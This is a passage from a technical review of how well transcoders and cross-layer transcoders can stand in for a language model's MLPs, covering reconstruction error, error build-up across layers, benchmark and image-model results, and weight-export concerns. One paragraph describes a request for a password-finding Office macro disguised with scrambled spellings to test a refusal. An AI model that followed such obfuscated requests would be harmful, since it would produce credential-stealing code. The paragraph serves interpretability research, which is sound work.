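Ameisen and colleagues call the part of the MLP output that transcoders fail to reconstruct "dark matter". They attribute some of it to rare concepts, because even millions of features are too few to cover every concept the model might represent. Adding features covers more of these concepts, but each new feature covers a rarer one than the last, which would fit the slow gains from wider transcoders on Qwen3-8B.

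Another part is dense structure, meaning computation that many neurons share at once. An experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows how much the limit on active features matters. They trained ordinary gated MLPs, without this limit, to imitate the MLP in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. An MLP with the same 10,240 neurons as the original left 2.3% of the variance unexplained. One with 1,280 neurons left 15.2% unexplained with only about 10 million parameters, compared with about 84 million in Gemma Scope 2's narrower transcoder for the same layer.

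These errors aren't directly comparable with those for Qwen3-8B because they come from a different model. Still, they support the view that sparsity causes most of a transcoder's error. Someone who wants an accurate copy of the MLPs and doesn't need to interpret it would do better to train a dense student than a transcoder.

Some structure may also not fit the form of a feature, which adds one fixed vector in varying amounts. McDougall and colleagues list the search for truly nonlinear features as an open problem. Gemma 3 4B, for example, represents position within a line of text as a curve. When Shabalin and Piotrowski averaged the residual-stream vectors at each character position, the averages in layers 18 and 22 formed a smooth spiral. Several transcoder features in layer 20 each respond most strongly around one position. A few such features can approximate the spiral in pieces, but positions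 between two peaks get only a blend of the neighboring vectors.

It is less clear how much error comes from having to compute the MLP's output from its input. A sparse autoencoder trained on the output only has to reconstruct what it is given, so its task should be easier. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes conflicting evidence. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did as well as sparse autoencoders or better on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while the first Gemma Scope release reported that transcoders did strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

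Reconstruction error also leaves part of the model's prediction unexplained, though a lower error doesn't guarantee a more complete explanation. On 100 prompts, *Cross-Layer TopK* measured how much of the influence on the predicted token came from the prompt only through features, and how much began in the corrections for reconstruction error. In its best CLT, which had an error of 27%, features carried 62% of the influence and corrections contributed 38%. The JumpReLU CLT had the highest error, 32%, but its features carried 59%, slightly more than in two CLTs with lower errors, because it had more active features for influence to pass through.

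### Unusual text

Researchers usually measure these errors on text similar to the training data. The validation set for the Qwen3-8B CLTs comes from the same mixture of web text, reasoning and instruction data as the training set, and McDougall and colleagues evaluate mostly on text from Gemma 3's pretraining distribution. Both groups also exclude some tokens that a working replacement would have to process. McDougall and colleagues mask special tokens such as the start-of-text marker, and the Qwen3-8B team discards tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of which are the first token of a text.

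Ameisen and colleagues describe an example further from the training text. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an Office macro that would search for passwords, with part of the request scrambled into odd spellings and capitals, and the model refused. When they traced the refusal, nearly everything on the scrambled tokens was correction rather than features. They found features related to refusal at the start of the model's reply, but couldn't trace where those features got their input. The original MLPs had evidently extracted enough from the scrambled words for the model to refuse, and the CLT had missed most of it.

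This result comes from one prompt, which the researchers chose to illustrate a failure, and it measures the share of a chart rather than the error in an MLP's output. But their explanation, that the CLT predicts poorly on text unlike its training data, would apply to any transcoder. They add that even a CLT with zero error on its training text could have learned a different function from the original model's and be badly wrong on other text.

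Milder changes in the text seem to harm reconstruction less. To make transcoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues further trained the base models' transcoders on the chat models' own replies. They cite earlier work that found most features carry over and reconstruction quality survives. The training text therefore determines much of what a set of transcoders can imitate. A team could lower the error on scrambled requests by adding many of them to the training text. A developer who wants to know where an exported set would be accurate should ask what text it was trained on.

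### Mixture-of-experts models

All the errors above come from dense models or from Claude models whose architecture Anthropic hasn't published in full. Many of the largest closed models probably use mixture-of-experts layers, as most of the leading open ones do. These layers replace the single MLP with many small ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This lets a layer have many neurons but use only a fraction of them at a time.

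Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The layer has 257 experts with 512 neurons each, or 131,584 neurons in total. One expert is always on, and the router picks eight of the other 256 for each token. A typical transcoder for a model of this size would have 262,144 features, only about two per neuron. In a dense model such as Gemma 3 4B, the same width gives about 26 per neuron.

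They then counted how many of the layer's neurons had a neuron feature, meaning a feature whose encoder and decoder closely match the neuron's. With ordinary training, 25.6% did. When they initialized the encoders with the original neurons' directions, which requires access to the weights, the share rose to 44.0%. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 93% of neurons had a match at the usual width, by a somewhat looser test.

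These percentages measure coverage of the neurons, not reconstruction error, and one can change much more than the other. In the experiment with dense students, cutting the student to an eighth of the original's width reduced the share of matched neurons from 72.6% to 0.9% but raised the unexplained variance only from 2.3% to 15.2%. The transcoders for the mixture-of-experts layer might therefore predict its output better than their coverage suggests. Other work on mixture-of-experts models doesn't measure this either. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to one Qwen3 model and notes that it reconstructs the layer's output with some error, but an autoencoder doesn't have to imitate the experts' computation.

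Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against any transcoder with fewer than four times as many features as the MLP has neurons. They argue that a transcoder with about as many features as neurons may learn imperfect copies of the neurons without finding anything new. In their view, training it is then much like ordinary distillation, and a gated MLP would probably be just as good a student. The rule also excludes some transcoders for dense models, such as Gemma Scope 2's narrower ones for the 27B model, which have fewer features than the MLPs have neurons.

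They conclude that for mixture-of-experts models, the rule in practice means not using transcoders at all. At four features per neuron, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would need about 526,000 features per layer. Ordinary transcoders of that width for all 40 layers would have about 86 billion parameters, nearly two and a half times as many as the whole model, and a CLT would have more than 900 billion. The largest closed models could need far more. A team that followed this advice would study the original neurons instead, but those are part of the weights that a closed developer is trying to keep private.

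## What happens when every MLP is replaced at once?

The errors in the previous section come from transcoders that receive clean inputs, which only a model with its original MLPs can supply. Someone who had an exported set of transcoders and the attention layers, but not the MLPs, would have to run the full replacement model, where errors build up uncorrected from layer to layer. Testing this model is the most direct way to find out whether a full set works as a copy. The results below come almost entirely from small models.

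### How one layer's error reaches the next

Take a layer somewhere in the middle of the model. Let $M$ be its MLP and $T$ its transcoder. Let $x$ be the vector that enters the MLP in the original model, and $x'$ the vector that arrives at the same point in the replacement model. The error in the layer's output then has two parts:

$$T(x') - M(x) = \big[T(x') - M(x')\big] + \big[M(x') - M(x)\big]$$

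The first bracket is the transcoder's error on $x'$. It can be larger than on clean inputs because the training data contained no vectors from the replacement model. The second bracket would remain even with a perfect transcoder, since the original MLP's output for $x'$ would also differ from its output for $x$. At the first MLP, $x'$ equals $x$, so the second bracket is zero. At every later layer both brackets contribute, and their sum becomes part of the next layer's input.

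A threshold can turn a small change in a feature's score into a large change in its activation. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and a score of 1.05 on the clean vector. If the altered vector lowers the score to 0.95, the activation drops from 1.05 to 0, and the feature no longer contributes to the prediction. Similarly, a small increase in the score can switch on a feature that should stay off.

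Attention spreads errors between positions. The full replacement model computes its attention patterns from vectors that the transcoders have altered, so a token may attend to the wrong earlier position. It may also attend to the right position but pick up an error that a transcoder introduced there.

Not every error grows, however. Ameisen and colleagues observed that residual-stream vectors in their 18-layer model get longer with depth, so the model has to keep amplifying any information that later layers use. An early error that no later layer amplifies therefore shrinks as a share of the stream, but one that resembles a real signal may be amplified too. The equation alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

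### The 50% figure

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model using their largest CLT, which has 10 million features. The replacement model's top-ranked token matched the original's on 50% of the test tokens. Agreement rose with the size of the CLT, and CLTs did better than ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features. This CLT had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% on clean inputs, so a CLT can explain almost nine tenths of the variance and still disagree with the original model's top-ranked token half the time.

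The figure depends heavily on the choice of tokens. The researchers took short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding books. They kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with a probability below 80%. For example, one passage ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled".

These two conditions probably affect the agreement figure in opposite directions. The 80% limit excludes easy tokens, on which a replacement would nearly always agree with the original, so including them would raise agreement. The other condition excludes tokens that the original predicted incorrectly. The original's predictions on those often have low confidence, and a small disturbance can change its top prediction, so including them would probably lower agreement.

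The 50% agreement measured on the tested kind of token can't be converted into a figure for ordinary text, because the result would depend on numbers that weren't measured. Suppose a quarter of the tokens in ordinary text were easy, a quarter were of the tested kind, and the original model got the other half wrong. If agreement on these groups were 95%, 50% and 40%, overall agreement would be about 56%. If the 40% were 60% instead, it would be about 66%.

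Because the test tokens were selected so that the original model was right on all of them, the replacement was wrong wherever it disagreed. Its accuracy on this set was therefore 50%, compared with 100% for the original. On ordinary text, some disagreements would be harmless, and a few would be improvements.

Ameisen and colleagues don't report such a figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their introduction, they mention a match in about half of cases without naming a model, but their detailed result is for the 18-layer model. The Haiku CLT had nearly twice the reconstruction error, so its agreement might well be lower, but the two models differ in too many ways to estimate by how much.

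Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a similar number, 59% "token accuracy", for a CLT built for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. The CLT has 589,824 features, of which an average of 79 are active per token. The post calls the 59% consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' results but does not define the test. If Goodfire counted all tokens rather than only the uncertain ones, 59% could be a weaker result than the 50%.

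### The loss in a model of cells

Loss and KL divergence give a fuller picture than top-1 agreement. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, measured both on a 410-million-parameter language model adapted to biology. It reads a cell as a list of gene names, ordered mainly by how active each gene is, and predicts the cell's type. The team trained a transcoder with 8,192 features for each layer, using 60 million tokens of data on heart cells. They then compared the original model with one that used transcoders for all its MLPs and one that had no MLPs at all:

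| | Original | Transcoders | No MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 2.48 | 4.63 | 12.67 |
| Typical probability of the correct token | 8.4% | 1.0% | 0.0003% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 2.41 | 10.52 |

The middle row is calculated from the losses as $e^{-\text{loss}}$, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the correct token.

Replacing every MLP with a transcoder adds 2.15 to the loss, which means the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of more than eight. Removing the MLPs adds 10.19, so by that comparison the transcoders recover 79% of what the MLPs contribute. Removal is a weak baseline, though, because almost any substitute would look good beside it. Giving every token in the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 the same probability would produce a loss of about 10.8, and the model without its MLPs does worse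 than that. Replacing each MLP's output with its average, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for single layers, would be a stricter baseline.

These transcoders were also small, with only two features per neuron, half the minimum that Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend. Hosokawa and colleagues trained them with an L1 penalty, which keeps activations too low. When they inspected 20 random features from one layer, they could match only seven to a specific gene or gene family. This was a small first attempt on specialized data, and a wider set with more training would probably do better.

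### A 98.7% match that may not be comparable

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a far closer match in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which studies how Qwen3 models of four sizes save, update and recall facts about a user. They trace circuits with public transcoders that have 163,840 features per layer. To check the transcoders, they compared the replacement model's predictions with the original's on 50 prompts for each of the three memory tasks. Top-1 agreement was 98.7% for the 0.6B model and at least 97.3% for the larger ones. The average KL divergence was at most 0.0026, roughly a thousandth of the cell model's value.

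The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. Each prompt contributed a single token position, so 98.7% corresponds to 148 matches out of 150. The positions are also unusually constrained, because each prompt stops partway through a structured answer. In the updating task, for example, the instructions allow only ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE to come next.

More seriously, the 98.7% may not describe a full replacement model. Mao and colleagues trace circuits with local replacement models, which include error corrections. In describing the fidelity test, they don't say whether it used the same corrections. If it did, only rounding could cause a mismatch, and we can't learn anything about the transcoders from the test.

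Some details fit that explanation. The experiments used bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, so rounding could reverse an occasional near-tie. Two of the four models had transcoders with especially few active features, which normally increases the error, yet these two models matched at least as well as the others. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the 4B transcoders from the same public collection and described them as weak. None of this proves that the test included corrections, and easy prompts could also produce high agreement.

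Mao and colleagues found no detectable circuits for saving or recalling facts in the 0.6B model, and they cite the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. If the test used corrections, it can't rule that out. For an export decision, the 98.7% shouldn't be compared with the 50% until it is clear what kind of model produced the higher figure.

### Three ways to run the test

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows how much the result depends on the way researchers run the replacement. The team trained a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model to a loss of 2.71. They then replaced all four MLPs at once, with either ordinary transcoders or a CLT, and compared the added loss with that of their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD splits the original weight matrices into simple pieces and uses only a few of them on each token. At equal sparsity, transcoders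 trained in the standard way added more loss than VPD.

That comparison favored VPD because its training objective includes the model's final predictions, while standard transcoders are trained only to reconstruct each MLP's output. The team therefore trained more transcoders to minimize the KL divergence of the final predictions. They used the clean-input and error-propagating protocols, plus a single-layer protocol that replaces one MLP with a transcoder and keeps the other three. They then tested each set of transcoders under all three protocols. In the clean-input runs, the transcoders read the original model's residual stream, but their outputs still determined the replacement model's final predictions.

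Only the error-propagating protocol is possible for a recipient who lacks the original MLPs. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ordinary transcoders with 8 to 32 active features per layer added the following amounts to the loss:

| Protocol in training | Added loss, same protocol | Added loss, different protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 with errors propagating |
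| Error propagating | As low as 0.32 | About 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Single layer | About 0.13 to 0.19 | About 0.56 to 0.99 with all four inserted |

The first row matters most for export. With clean inputs, the best set has a loss of about 2.89, close to the original model's 2.71, but sets trained this way have a loss of roughly 5.6 to 6.2 when run as a recipient would have to run them. A reviewer who saw only the clean-input figure would greatly overestimate how well the set works on its own.

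The training objective helps explain the collapse. Under the clean-input protocol, a transcoder can output any vector that leads to the right final prediction, because its output never reaches a later transcoder. Once errors propagate, these vectors reach later transcoders that were never trained on inputs like them.

Transcoders trained with errors propagating have the opposite problem. They learn to compensate for the errors of earlier transcoders, so when their inputs are clean, they correct errors that aren't there. Together they may work fairly well even though individual transcoders approximate their MLPs poorly. The CLTs showed the same pattern.

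Transcoders trained one layer at a time were the most robust. Each was trained with the original model's other layers in place, which limited how far its output could drift from the true one. If the losses from four separate replacements added up, the total would be about 0.52 to 0.76. The measured range with all four inserted was 0.56 to 0.99, so the interaction between layers made the result moderately worse. Errors can build up more in a large model, which has dozens of layers rather than four.

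These results don't show that standard transcoders would collapse in the same way. Standard transcoders have to match each MLP's output, so they have less freedom to write unusual vectors. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLT on clean inputs with the standard objective, and its full replacement model still predicted half of the selected tokens correctly.

VPD added about 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. It is stable largely because it uses pieces of the original computation instead of a separate imitation. That makes it useful for research but no safer to export, because the pieces, together with a small remainder, add up to the original weight matrices.

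### Why reconstruction and prediction can come apart

Reconstruction error is much easier to measure than the full replacement model's performance, but it may not predict that performance well. This is because it weights errors equally in every direction, while later layers respond to some directions far more than others.

Suppose the final vector has three entries. The first is the score for "mat", the second is the score for "floor", and no token's score depends on the third. The original vector is (2, 1.5, 3), so "mat" ranks first. An error of (0, 0, 1) has a squared size of 1 but changes no token's score. A smaller error of (−0.6, 0, 0), with a squared size of 0.36, lowers the score for "mat" to 1.4 and puts "floor" first.

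An experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows the same split in real models. They distinguish *reconstruction*, which they measure by FVU, from *replacement*, which they measure by how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's. They pruned the original MLPs to their most active neurons on each token, between 32 and 128 per layer, then multiplied each layer's output by a learned square matrix:

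$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{recon}}\, y_{\mathrm{pruned}} + b$$

The matrix starts as the identity, which leaves the output unchanged, and training adjusts it for 10,000 steps. Without this correction, the pruned neurons had higher KL divergence and reconstruction error than transcoders, as Ameisen and colleagues had found earlier. With it, their KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but their reconstruction error stayed higher. The pattern held across models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

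The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers trained the correction partly on the KL divergence from the original model's predictions but describe no such training for the public transcoders. Some of the neurons' advantage may therefore come from the training objective rather than the neurons. Even so, the method with the larger reconstruction error had the more accurate predictions.

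The original model's architecture also affects the result. At a similar number of active features, transcoders for Gemma 3 had a higher KL divergence than those for Llama and Qwen. Shabalin and Piotrowski link this to Gemma 3's extra rescaling step. An error threshold that worked for one model family could therefore be misleading for another.

FVU is weak evidence of how well an exported set copies the original model. Someone assessing the export would need the KL divergence of the full replacement model, measured with live attention and with errors allowed to propagate.

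### What a short period of training on predictions gains

If reconstruction is an imperfect target, one remedy is to train on the predictions directly. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* describes this approach for sparse autoencoders. It is called end-to-end training, and it minimizes the KL divergence from the original model's predictions instead of the reconstruction error. But every training step then involves running the language model both with and without the autoencoder and passing gradients back through the language model. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that this typically quadruples total compute.

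Karvonen's cheaper alternative is to train an autoencoder the standard way and add the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, or 0.5 to 10% of a typical run. The loss in this final stage is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. Training recomputes $\alpha$ for every batch and treats it as a constant, so both terms have equal weight. If the squared error were 20 and the KL divergence 0.1, $\alpha$ would be 200. Without this adjustment, the squared error term would be much larger than the KL term. Karvonen keeps the squared error in the loss because many different internal vectors can lead to the same prediction, so training on the KL divergence alone tends to make the reconstruction worse.

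On a 160-million-parameter model and on Gemma 2 2B, this final stage reduced the added cross-entropy loss by 20 to 50%. It usually matched or beat full end-to-end training, in about half the time. The exception was an autoencoder with only 20 active features, for which 25 million tokens weren't enough. Sparse transcoder sets might also need a longer final stage.

Other fixes achieved similar gains. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes leaving the autoencoder unchanged and training small additions to the language model's weights. Another fix adds a simple linear correction after the autoencoder. Combining these fixes with the final stage brought little further improvement, so Karvonen suspects that they all remove the same, easily correctable error.

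The extra stage also had mixed effects on interpretability. It made the individual features of ReLU autoencoders match known concepts better, but the autoencoders did worse on a test of removing an unwanted association from a classifier.

Karvonen's percentages may not carry over to a full set of transcoders, because an autoencoder that reconstructs activations at one point in the model doesn't have to handle errors from earlier transcoders. McDougall and colleagues use a similar final stage for some of the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, so the method is practical for transcoders. Using it on a full set could bring an additional gain, because the transcoders can learn to work together.

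The 67-million-parameter model gives a rough idea of that gain. With all four MLPs replaced, the best transcoders trained one layer at a time added 0.56 to the loss, and the best ones trained with errors propagating added 0.32, about 43% less. Both were trained on the KL divergence throughout, so the difference comes from training the layers together. Part of that difference comes from transcoders compensating for one another's errors, which makes the set a better replacement but a less reliable guide to what each original MLP does.

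## How much of the original's capability survives?

It is hard to tell from the added losses in the previous section how useful a replacement model would be. An extra 0.3 might be trivial or ruinous for someone who wants the model to answer questions. One way to find out is to measure how much training the original needed to reach the replacement model's loss. Another is to score the replacement model on a task. Researchers have done the first mostly for single layers and small models, and the second mostly for models that handle images.

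### Loss as a share of training compute

*Pretraining compute recovered* is the share of its total training compute that the original model had used by the time its loss fell to the modified model's level. A replacement model with a score of 30% predicts text about as well as the original did 30% of the way through training.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports this metric for its 67-million-parameter model. The modified versions run on the pieces into which VPD splits the original weight matrices, with different rules for which pieces to use on each token:

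| Version | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the small remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important pieces weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with some importance for the token | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.94 is 0.23 above the original's, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 6.7% to 5.3%. The original had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so by this measure the change loses what the original gained in the last 88% of training.

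The conversion from loss to compute depends only on the original's training curve, so it should also work for the transcoders that the same team put into this model, even though none of these versions is a transcoder and VPD covers the attention layers as well as the MLPs. With all four MLPs replaced, the best set trained with errors propagating has a loss of 3.03, which corresponds to slightly less than 8% of the compute. The best set trained one layer at a time has a loss of 3.27, which is outside the published range, but the trend suggests a few percent. Both conversions assume that the team measured all these losses on similar text.

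The percentages are so low because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly afterward. An untrained model, which spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, has a loss of about 10.8. The first 8% of training brought this down to 3.02, and the other 92% lowered it by only another 0.31. Common words and basic grammar help with nearly every token, so learning them cuts the average loss quickly. Learning a fact that matters for one token in a thousand barely changes the average, however much training it takes.

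The share is just as sensitive to reductions in loss. Halving the added loss of 0.23 would raise the share from 12% to roughly 30%. Somewhat better transcoder training, or a little retraining by a recipient, could therefore raise it a lot.

Two models with equal loss can also have different abilities. The original at 12% of its training hadn't yet learned some things, while a replacement model has fully trained attention layers but has lost part of what the MLPs contributed, so the two may fail on different questions. The percentage also probably overstates the compute needed to match the replacement model from scratch. Most training runs lower the learning rate toward the end, which reduces the loss further, and a checkpoint from partway through is saved before that happens. A fresh run planned to use 12% of the compute would therefore probably beat the 12% checkpoint.

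### What one layer costs

The older figures are for replacing a single layer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, trained a transcoder on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The transcoder had a skip path and 32,768 features, 32 of which were active on each token. Replacing the MLP with this transcoder raised the model's loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data, which for a model of fixed size is also about 25% of the compute.

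Removing the MLP's output raised the loss to roughly its level 10–15% of the way through training. The transcoder therefore did better than no output at all, but much of the increase in loss remained. The estimate is rough because Pythia's loss on the 10,000 test prompts didn't fall steadily during training, so several checkpoints could match the same loss. In their next step, Paulo and Belrose used another language model to predict each feature's activation from a written description. They expected that rewriting every MLP with this method, rather than with ordinary transcoders, would make the model "completely unusable".

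The figure is similar for GPT-4, a much larger model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained autoencoders on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, inserting one with 16 million features raised the loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

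An autoencoder at that point disrupts the model more than a transcoder does, because everything the earlier layers have computed has to pass through it, while a transcoder affects only what one MLP adds. In Pythia, an autoencoder on the residual stream left the equivalent of about 10% of the training, compared with 25% for the transcoder. The GPT-4 figure is therefore a poor estimate of what one transcoder would do to GPT-4, and an even worse estimate for a full set.

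Replacing every layer adds the errors of all the other transcoders and the interactions between those errors. In a rough comparison using the 67-million-parameter model, replacing one of its four MLPs increased the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, which corresponds to about 16 to 27% of the compute, close to the Pythia result. Replacing all four lowered that figure to below 8%. Pythia 160M has twelve MLPs and large models have dozens, but the damage can't simply be multiplied by the number of layers, because later training methods have improved on the ones behind these figures.

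The percentages are also hard to compare across models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* warns that such comparisons assume the models were about equally compute-optimal, meaning that they struck a similar balance between model size and training data. When a developer trains a small model for a very long time, the loss curve ends in a long, nearly flat stretch, so even a slight rise in loss is equivalent to undoing a large share of the training.

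A replacement model with a low compute percentage can still be capable, because a tenth of the compute used to train a frontier model can exceed all the compute used to train a smaller one. A developer assessing an export would need to know what a model with that loss can do, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell.

### Image models on real tasks

Vision models provide the clearest task scores. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, worked with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors for a list of class names and picks the closest. The team trained CLTs on clean inputs and tested them with errors propagating. These are the accuracies for a 12-layer version called ViT-B/32, using TopK with 128 active features:

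| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 | 61.2% | 43.1% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 | 62.1% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | 54.8% | 41.3% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | 51.1% | 39.1% | 68.9% |

Replacing the last five MLPs made almost no difference to accuracy. An error affects all the layers after it, so errors in late layers have few others to disturb. Replacing all twelve MLPs lowered accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points, leaving 83 to 91% of the original score. Ordinary transcoders did slightly better than CLTs in this test on all three datasets.

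A second version, ViT-B/16, divides each image into smaller patches and lost less accuracy under replacement. On ImageNet-100, its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.1% when a JumpReLU CLT replaced all twelve MLPs. With a TopK CLT it fell to 80.9%, although the two CLTs had nearly the same reconstruction error, 5.0% and 5.5%. A third rule, which keeps the largest scores whether positive or negative, had an error of 9.2% and reduced accuracy to 70.8%.

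The 83.1% is the best evidence so far that a full set of transcoders can preserve a useful ability almost intact. The paper's other near-perfect scores are less relevant because Chatzoudis and colleagues got them by replacing the MLPs at only one special token, which gathers information about the whole image and supplies the image's final vector. Accuracy stayed within about a point of the original, but the original MLPs still processed every patch of the image.

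Classification also tolerates errors better than text generation does. The model makes one choice from a short list, so many errors in its internal vectors don't change the answer, and a wrong answer isn't fed back in as input. The test images came from the same datasets as the CLTs' training images. A language model repeatedly chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, each choice becomes part of its next input, and its users may give it text unlike the CLTs' training data.

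In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested transcoders on a more demanding task, image generation. They trained transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell, which generates images from text prompts by removing noise in four steps. They then replaced 32 MLPs at once, with no error corrections, and generated images for 512 prompts. In the ten examples they show, the images keep the overall composition, object placement and style of the original model's images. Most of the differences are in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

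They also compared the images in the compressed numerical form the model produces before decoding. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.78. It was 0.84 for FLUX.1 dev and 0.92 for another model, SD3.5-medium, whose transcoders used far more features per token. The FLUX.1 dev replacement ran for 50 steps instead of four and still stayed closer to its original, so using imperfect transcoders for more steps doesn't always make the outputs drift further apart.

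These results, however, come from a partial replacement. The 32 replaced MLPs belong to the first 16 blocks of FLUX.1, which process text and image separately. Another three blocks of that kind and 38 of a different kind kept their original weights, and may have corrected some of the errors the replacements introduced. Cosine similarity also measures likeness rather than quality, so a replacement model could generate an equally good picture of a different cat and get a low score.

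### The missing language benchmark

None of the language-model studies above tests a full replacement model on a standard benchmark or scores long text that the model generates. *Cross-Layer TopK*, for example, evaluates reconstruction, circuits, training speed and scaling. Someone may have published such a test elsewhere, but the most prominent work on transcoders doesn't include one.

Researchers already have the transcoders they need to run the missing test. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes training them, with 131,072 features each, for the MLPs it targets in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With Gemma Scope 2, any well-equipped team could run the test on a 27-billion-parameter model. Researchers probably haven't made the test a priority because they use transcoders to study the original model, and for that purpose they can add the error corrections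 back.

Average loss can hide the disappearance of an entire ability, which is a serious problem when deciding whether to export a replacement model. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on specialist knowledge, and the replacement model's loss on those tokens rises by 5. The probability it assigns to the correct token falls by a factor of about 150, but average loss rises by only 0.005. Conversely, average loss might rise by 0.2 because the model is slightly less sure of its wording everywhere, even if nearly all its answers stay intact.

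Experiments with *transcoder adapters* come closest to filling the gap. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) started from a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by training the base model further to reason at length before answering. They replaced the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's. Beside each MLP they put a transcoder that approximates the difference between its output and that of the MLP it replaced. The transcoders therefore have to reproduce only the effect of the extra training on the MLPs' output, and the base model's MLPs supply the rest.

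They compared the result with a hybrid that had the same attention layers and base MLPs but no transcoders:

| Model | Top-1 disagreement with the reasoning model | Responses cut short for repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 0% | 0.2% |
| Adapter, about 10 active features per layer | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Adapter, about 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Hybrid without transcoders | 28.5% | 31.6% |

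On four benchmarks of mathematics and graduate-level science, the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy that the extra training had added. Answers produced with the adapters also matched the reasoning model's usual length, from about 4,000 tokens on one benchmark to 13,000 on another. Fine-tuning the MLPs directly left a similar gap in accuracy, so Hu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in training data rather than to the transcoders.

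Sparse features can evidently sustain a valuable skill over thousands of tokens. But the adapters had much less to learn than a full set of MLP replacements would, because the base model already supplied the language ability and most of the mathematical ability. Their high scores therefore don't indicate how well a model with no original MLPs would perform.

The hybrid combined the reasoning model's attention layers with MLPs from a close relative, and it agreed with the reasoning model on more than 70% of tokens. But it solved only 5% of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while an adapter with 1.4 active features per layer solved 26%. The hybrid's answers on the four benchmarks averaged about 1,200 tokens and showed little sign of extended reasoning. A replacement model could also agree with the original on most tokens but lack the ability that made the original worth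 protecting.

### Small disagreements and long outputs

Two models that agree on most tokens are still unlikely to write the same long text. Suppose each model always picks its top-ranked token, and the two agree with probability $p$ at every position, independently. The chance that they write the same $n$ tokens is $p^n$. With 90% agreement and 50 tokens, this is $0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$.

| Agreement per token | Average tokens before the first difference | Chance of 50 identical tokens | Chance of 1,000 identical tokens |
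|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | About 1 in 10¹⁵ | Practically zero |
| 90% | 9 | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 99 | 61% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 95% | 37% |

Real disagreements cluster in passages where many continuations are plausible, so they aren't independent, and long exact matches are more common than the table implies. If half of all texts had 98% agreement and the other half 82%, the average would still be 90%, but about 18% of the 50-token outputs would match exactly.

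The agreement figure is measured where both models are given the same preceding text, so it no longer applies after their outputs first differ. It also counts every disagreement equally. One model might write "large" instead of "big" and still reach the same conclusion as the other, or it might write 7 instead of 8 in the second line of a calculation and get everything after it wrong.

Most applications pick tokens partly at random, so even two runs of the original model on the same prompt soon diverge. Diverging from the original's text therefore doesn't by itself show that the replacement model is less capable. A fair test would generate many complete answers from each model and compare how many are correct.

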